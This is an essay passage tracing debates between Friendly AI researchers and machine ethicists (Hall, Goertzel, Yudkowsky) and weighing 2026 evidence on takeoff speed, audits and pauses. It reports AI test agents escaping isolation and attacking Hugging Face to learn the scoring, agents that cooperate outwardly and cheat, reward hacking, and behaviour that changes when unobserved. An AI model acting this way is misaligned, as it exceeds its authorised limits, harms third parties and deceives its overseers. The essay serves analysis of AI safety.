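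### What the Institute cited

In October 2009, three visiting fellows of the Institute took its concerns to a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, argued that machine ethicists were relying on four assumptions that might not hold for a superintelligence:

- The machine cannot redesign itself.
- People are powerful enough to give it reasons to cooperate.
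- Designers can test it in surroundings much like those where it will work.
- Designers can improve it in small steps, with people supervising.

They concluded that such a machine would need explicit values that fully reflect humanity's, because rules fitted to familiar situations would fail in new ones.

Hall had written about much of this. He had asked how a machine would judge changes to its own utility function, and had relied on the second assumption when he argued that rewards and punishments could steer a self-interested AI. Yet Shulman and colleagues cite him only once, in a list of five authors who thought superintelligence likely enough to deserve attention. They cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro for the problems themselves, so machine ethicists in the audience would not have learned that Hall had also written about self-modifying AI. They don't cite Goertzel at all.

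Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used Hall twice in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. A footnote refers readers to two of his works on self-improving AI. One is evidently his new chapter in the Andersons' machine ethics book, which the Institute cited only as further reading.

The other use was to criticise Hall's appeal to the lower crime rate among people with high IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain the pattern. They thought people feel warmly about intelligence and so expect intelligent beings to have other good qualities, and they gave Hall as an example of an AI researcher making this mistake. The criticism is fair, but it ignores his warnings about a "superhuman psychopath" and his moral invariants, which were a more serious argument.

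### The survey of 2015

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey drew far more on the work of both authors. Sotala worked at the Institute, and he and Yampolskiy thanked Goertzel, Hibbard and Waser, among others, for comments.

Sotala and Yampolskiy took a way of classifying forecasts from Bugaj and Goertzel, though they borrowed mostly the labels. The three scenarios are a soft takeoff, a hard takeoff, and "capped intelligence", in which AGIs stay roughly as intelligent as people. Bugaj and Goertzel had called a takeoff hard if it lasted months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended this to a few years because they thought even that might be too little time for society to react.

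When discussing regulation, they also repeated Goertzel and Pitt's argument that nobody can say where narrow AI ends and AGI begins, though they still supported regulation in general. They compared Goertzel and Pitt's case for starting AGI development while computers are primitive with Yudkowsky's warning about building AGI before anyone knows which designs are safe, but did not choose between them.

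They mostly treated the proposals as candidates to assess:

| Proposal | What Sotala and Yampolskiy made of it |
|---|---|
| Hall's moral invariants | Unworkable, and perhaps not enough to preserve even human survival |
| Hall's and Goertzel and Pitt's AIs that police one another | Useful only if most of the AIs are already safe |
| Goertzel's human-like memory systems and moral stages | Human-like designs in general have some promise, depending on how fragile human values are |
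| Coherent blended volition | Probably easier to compute than CEV, but useless if a hard takeoff comes first, and one person could block a consensus |
| GOLEM | An example of formal verification, which may prove impossible but deserves an attempt |
| AI nanny | Some promise, but perhaps no easier to specify than a freer AGI |

Hall's invariants received the most detailed rejection. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that an agent does better by appearing cooperative and cheating when it can get away with it than by cooperating honestly. They also cited psychological research in which people who feel powerful treat the weak as objects to manipulate and feel less compassion for their suffering. Hall could answer that an AI with open source code cannot hide its intentions, but Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that the pressure to be open lasts only while the AI needs others more than they need it.

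They organised the proposals using Wallach and Allen's distinction, from machine ethics, between top-down designs, which start from an ethical theory, and bottom-up ones, which evolve or imitate the processes behind human moral decisions. Goertzel's principle of joy, growth and choice therefore appears alongside Asimov's laws and Kant's categorical imperative. They discussed the Andersons' programs in the same section as CEV, and complained that the programs could hardly learn a rule that didn't fit the duties their makers had chosen.

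Sotala and Yampolskiy mixed the two literatures themselves. They still saw "two separate communities", one studying advanced AGI and the other mostly studying the AI of the day. They also left out much of machine ethics because they considered it too narrow for their purposes. Their survey, written about three years after the Andersons' book, should not have needed to separate the fields if Hall and Goertzel had brought them together.

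### Other routes between the fields

The Institute could reach machine ethicists without Hall or Goertzel. Muehlhauser and Helm asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles and enforce them to the letter throughout the universe forever. If we told it to minimise suffering, for example, it would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly. They supported their case with the Andersons' remark that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". They also invited readers to test other theories, including the duties behind the Andersons' programs.

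EthEl's duties would probably fail this test. A genie that respected autonomy only by honouring refusals could do well on all three duties by altering patients so that they never refused treatment. The Andersons did not design EthEl for anything so powerful, and they could reasonably call the test unfair. But this is a direct argument between the two fields about what machine ethics is for, and it did not depend on Hall or Goertzel. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) also addressed an academic audience directly. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, their chapter for a Cambridge handbook, covered near-term problems, the safety of AI as it approaches human intelligence, and the moral status of machines.

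James Moor has at least as good a claim as Hall to be called an intermediary. He wrote the first chapter in the Andersons' book and co-edited *Nanoethics*, which published a chapter by Hall in 2007, and *Singularity Hypotheses*, which published Muehlhauser and Helm's paper. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted his advice that "more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics".

An AGI design entered machine ethics through Stan Franklin, who edited the proceedings of the Memphis conference with Wang and Goertzel. His design, LIDA, contains many small programs called codelets. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, each codelet searches what the system perceives for a particular feature, and codelets form coalitions that compete for the system's attention. Wallach and Allen worked with Franklin on using this mechanism for moral decisions. For example, a moral codelet might detect that someone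 is in pain and join with others to bring this to the system's attention before it acts. The anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* reprints a 2011 paper by the three. Wallach and Allen developed their own proposals using Franklin's mechanism, which made this a closer collaboration than either Hall or Goertzel had with machine ethicists.

Goertzel's conferences also helped people in the other camp to influence AGI researchers. Daniel Dewey's paper "Learning What to Value" appeared in the proceedings of the 2011 conference. Dewey argued that an AI trained to maximise a reward will pursue it in any way it can, so people must stop it from earning rewards without doing what they want. He proposed "value learners", which start out uncertain about what people value and try to learn it. Suppose a household robot assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting a box of old letters thrown away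 and 30% to her treasuring them. If throwing them away is worth 1 point in the first case and −10 in the second, the expected value is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the robot leaves the box alone until it has more evidence.

Hibbard retracted his early proposals in a 2012 note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". Under those proposals, a machine could increase its reward by altering people, an objection for which Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Dewey. Hibbard then built on Dewey's value learners in a paper for the 2012 AGI conference. This is the clearest case on record of someone in this debate changing his mind. Goertzel co-edited the conference proceedings but did not contribute the argument.

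### How well the word "intermediary" fits

Citations don't record all of Goertzel's influence. He spent years talking with people at the Institute, and his complaints probably helped prompt Muehlhauser to admit that nobody had published a satisfactory argument for the scary idea. But this influence stayed among people who already expected superhuman AI. Goertzel argued most sharply with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Bostrom. He had no comparable dispute with the Andersons or with Wallach and Allen, whose work he mostly cited with approval, so he didn't act as an intermediary who brought objections from Friendly AI to machine ethics or back.

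The proposals also gave other researchers little to build on. Nobody built GOLEM, an AI nanny or a society of AGIs that police one another, so machine ethicists could not compare these designs with a working program like EthEl. The Institute paid for work on OpenCog, but four years later Goertzel and Pitt were still presenting their ethical measures for it as proposals.

Hall was an intermediary in a limited sense. He brought one idea to machine ethicists, that they should plan for machines able to rewrite themselves and surpass their makers. The Andersons gave it two chapters. By 2009 the Institute was making the same point to machine ethicists, so they would have heard it without him. His moral invariants reached both fields, but Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected them, and the Andersons published them but did not use them in their own method.

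The word fits Goertzel less well. He gave the Institute's researchers some useful labels, a few arguments about regulation and timing, and several designs to criticise. There is little sign that machine ethicists took anything from him. His conferences probably did more to connect people than his theories of machine morality did.

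## How later AI systems bear on the dispute

Hall, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about machines that nobody had built. By 2026, companies had AI systems that could write software, run experiments and break into other people's computers, so there is now evidence on some of the old disagreements. This evidence must be interpreted carefully because these systems are large language models, which none of the three had in mind. Developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, then train it further to give responses that people or other programs rate highly. The resulting system has no separate utility function like the one in Hall's model and no supergoal written by its developers.

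The behaviour of today's AI models matters more to Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the dispute than to Goertzel's. Their 2025 argument is about trained systems, so today's models are a fairly direct test of it. Goertzel is building a different kind of system, Hyperon, and could say that a language model's bad behaviour is little evidence against it, but then the behaviour of language models would be little evidence for or against Hyperon.

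### Whether learned values are good enough

Goertzel expected design and upbringing to give an AI good enough values, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce desires that nobody chose. Both views allow an AI to understand people very well, so evidence that an AI does so doesn't help decide between them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures their conduct with an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, had the best audit scores of any model the company had tested. It was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Goertzel would have hoped for this kind of progress, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one behave better.

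Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports more mixed results from its safety tests. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with harmless security work and with tasks that could serve either attackers or defenders. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

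These results don't look like a single concern for people growing stronger everywhere. They may partly reflect a trade-off, since a model that is more willing to help a security engineer will sometimes help a burglar. But a person who cared about the burglar's victims would try to tell the two apart, and training has to supply that part of good conduct.

Anthropic also tested how well a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable at this than Opus 5. Manipulating people requires a good grasp of what they believe and want, so this is a case of a model understanding people without caring about them. The result fits the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training fails by accident, because Anthropic reduced the safety training on purpose.

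How reassuring a good audit is depends on how rare failures need to be. If a model goes through 3,000 independent scenarios without a serious failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. At a million such tasks a day, that still allows up to 1,000 serious failures daily. Goertzel could accept this if each failure is small and people can correct it. Yudkowsky is concerned about an AI for which a single failure would be catastrophic, and no test of this size can rule out a single failure.

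The audit also could not distinguish an AI that wants approval from one that cares about people, however many scenarios it included. Both would score well, like the two pupils in Goertzel and Pitt's virtual world. Researchers would have to find out why a model behaves well, either by identifying its motives from its internal workings or by testing whether it behaves the same when it has good reason to think nobody is checking. Goertzel's view would gain strong support if models of very different ability kept behaving well under those conditions, and the Institute's would if conduct got worse as models became better at telling when people were watching.

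### How fast AI is improving

Yudkowsky had expected a hard takeoff, while Goertzel had expected a gradual approach to the human level. Hall had expected about a decade between the first general self-improving AIs and clearly superhuman ones.

The best-known measure of progress is the "50% time horizon", which METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites horizons of about four minutes for a model from March 2024, an hour and a half for one a year later, and 12 hours for one a year after that. It puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 8.

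The measure has limits. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks, so a project that needs ten of them in a row to succeed has about a one in a thousand chance of being finished. METR also had too few hard tasks to say more than that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described capabilities as growing fast and getting harder to measure.

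Time horizons also don't measure how much of the progress comes from AI speeding up AI research, as it would in a hard takeoff. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for this. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In September, it reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was still far from able to replace its researchers and engineers.

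Six weeks later, METR published a much more detailed study. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought most of the acceleration was due to AI.

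This can be reconciled with the September system card, though the two seem to conflict. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate of AI's share of the speedup as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is short of a doubling. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.4. METR also had newer data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the figure at about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

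METR and Anthropic disagreed about the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The figure of 1.9 should be treated with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

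Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, they estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals is different from speeding up a company. For example, if AI made about 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. The remaining 45% would then take up most of the time, which is Sotala and Yampolskiy's point about the human share of the work. The pace could therefore rise sharply if AI took over much of that remainder.

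So far, this is a soft takeoff at most. Two years of progress in one year is very fast, but it leaves people time to notice. Whether the takeoff stays soft depends on whether further progress speeds up research again. Suppose AI research now runs at twice its old speed, and every further two years' worth of progress doubles the speed again. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and the infinite series adds up to only two years. If the speed stays at double instead, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. METR saw no strong bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

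A few more years of the same measurements, on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, would do much to settle the dispute. The results would vindicate Hall and Goertzel if the pace levelled off as AI did more of the research, or Yudkowsky if it kept climbing.

### Hall's secretaries and truck drivers

Hall wrote in 2007 that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, "not computer science researchers or even programmers". Programming was in fact among the first skilled jobs that AI did well, although the forecast cannot strictly be tested yet because language models are not human-level in every respect.

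In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company published several other comparisons in the same article:

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program that trains a small AI | About 3 times as fast (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | Anthropic fixed the goal and the test in advance |
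| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months before) | 76% (May 2026) | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Proposing a better next step than a human researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Anthropic chose 129 moments where the human had taken a detour |

For comparison, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program in the first row four times as fast. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but even much lower figures would contradict the order Hall expected.

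In the same passage, Hall wrote that a properly structured AI could well be a better programmer than a person of otherwise similar ability. He doubted only that this would happen early. Programming skill probably came early in part because a computer can run a program and check the result, which gives a learning system millions of clear lessons. Secretarial work can rarely be checked this way.

Hall's mistake weakens his case against a fast takeoff, which relied on AI being late to contribute to AI research and on progress speeding up only once AIs rivalled human researchers. At Anthropic, progress sped up sooner. METR's interviewees said that AI mainly helped existing researchers work faster, and that little of the progress came from AIs working entirely on their own. Goertzel made a similar assumption when he tied a hard takeoff to an AI that had very obviously matched a highly intelligent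 person, but the feedback that drives a takeoff began, at least weakly, with systems well short of that level.

Hall was right to expect that money and talent would speed up the field before AI did. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

### Whether people can study early systems safely

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a good example of the research on limited AIs that Goertzel wanted, and it dealt with the step from weaker to stronger systems that worried the Institute. It tested whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people would have to do with a superhuman machine. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. A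 team of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran the tests and shared their findings, closed 97%.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. They worked for 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people in an ordinary working week, though at $18,000 they cost only $22.50 an hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Most importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products. AI can evidently help with research on its own safety, as Goertzel hoped, but the Institute's concern that a method may work in a small experiment and fail on the system that matters still applies.

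Studying an AI can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. This was one of several hacking incidents by AI agents that year. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

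The agents pursued a goal that made sense within the test by means that nobody had authorised, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. No human attacker was involved, and the agents didn't need a hard takeoff or any hatred of people. OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The case is also discouraging for Goertzel and Pitt's idea of a society of AGIs that correct one another, since more than half of these agents took part in the attack.

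The incident also supports Goertzel in one respect, because the damage was limited and investigators could learn from it. An accident with a more capable system might leave no one able to investigate. His plan therefore needs containment to improve at least as fast as the systems it contains, and OpenAI's containment had failed with the systems of 2026.

Goertzel also said in the post that IEET carried that he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs. He thought such people might use the systems directly, or rush to build a superhuman AI that then did harm of its own accord. The first has begun to happen. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude in an espionage campaign. AI could now support worse attacks too. In the first weeks of a defensive project, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in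 important software, and the defenders' difficulty became fixing them quickly enough. An attacker with a similar model would find the same flaws without having to fix them.

Both misuse and accidents have occurred, so the choice between them was partly a false one. Counting incidents would not show which is worse, because the Institute's case rests on a single catastrophe after which counting would stop. A better test would be for researchers to publish predictions of how the next model will behave, based on their work on weaker models, and then check how often they are right. Goertzel's approach requires those predictions to stay accurate as the gap between models widens.

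It also needs people to share what they learn, and commercial developers have a strong reason not to. According to METR (2026), its review of Opus 5.5 before release relied on ten business days of access and five test tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's cuts to METR's longer report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, one of Goertzel and Pitt's objections to secrecy, but considered that the smaller risk.

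### Whether developers will slow down

In 2010, Goertzel was sure that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, but he listed pausing AGI development because of its risks among the steps people might take after studying early systems. Muehlhauser also doubted that a voluntary halt would happen, so the two sides differed mainly over whether it was worth asking for one.

In June 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on *When AI builds itself*, writing that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described the request as one for a way to pause worldwide that outsiders could verify. That would be a more modest request, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause yet. On 12 September, Anthropic's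 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump did not.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses do not refute Goertzel's general prediction, because a pause at one company is far from a halt. But they show that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work for safety even when no law requires it, which people on both sides had reason to doubt.

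The pauses followed accidents, not a striking success of the kind Goertzel and Pitt called an "AGI Sputnik" moment. Trump's response resembles their forecast that some countries would press ahead, but they did not foresee that the leading companies would themselves ask for restraint.

Anthropic's own conduct shows how little a call to slow down may change at first. Ten days after Amodei made the call in his essay, the company released Opus 5.5 and described it as the new leading model. METR learned of three more models that were unreleased, the latest of which finished training in September or October. It also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which shows how much there was to slow down. But the period METR studied ended only weeks after the call, so the finding can't show that the call had no effect. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that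 bind its rivals, though a company that wanted only to win would have had little reason to give METR access.

A pause would be stronger evidence against Goertzel if the developer lost its lead by pausing, the pause lasted long enough for researchers to solve a particular safety problem, and outsiders could confirm that training had stopped. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed in the company could do some of that checking. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is improving, along with new safety measures. If that analysis matches METR's, the company will have to decide whether to slow its own work before its competitors agree to slow theirs.
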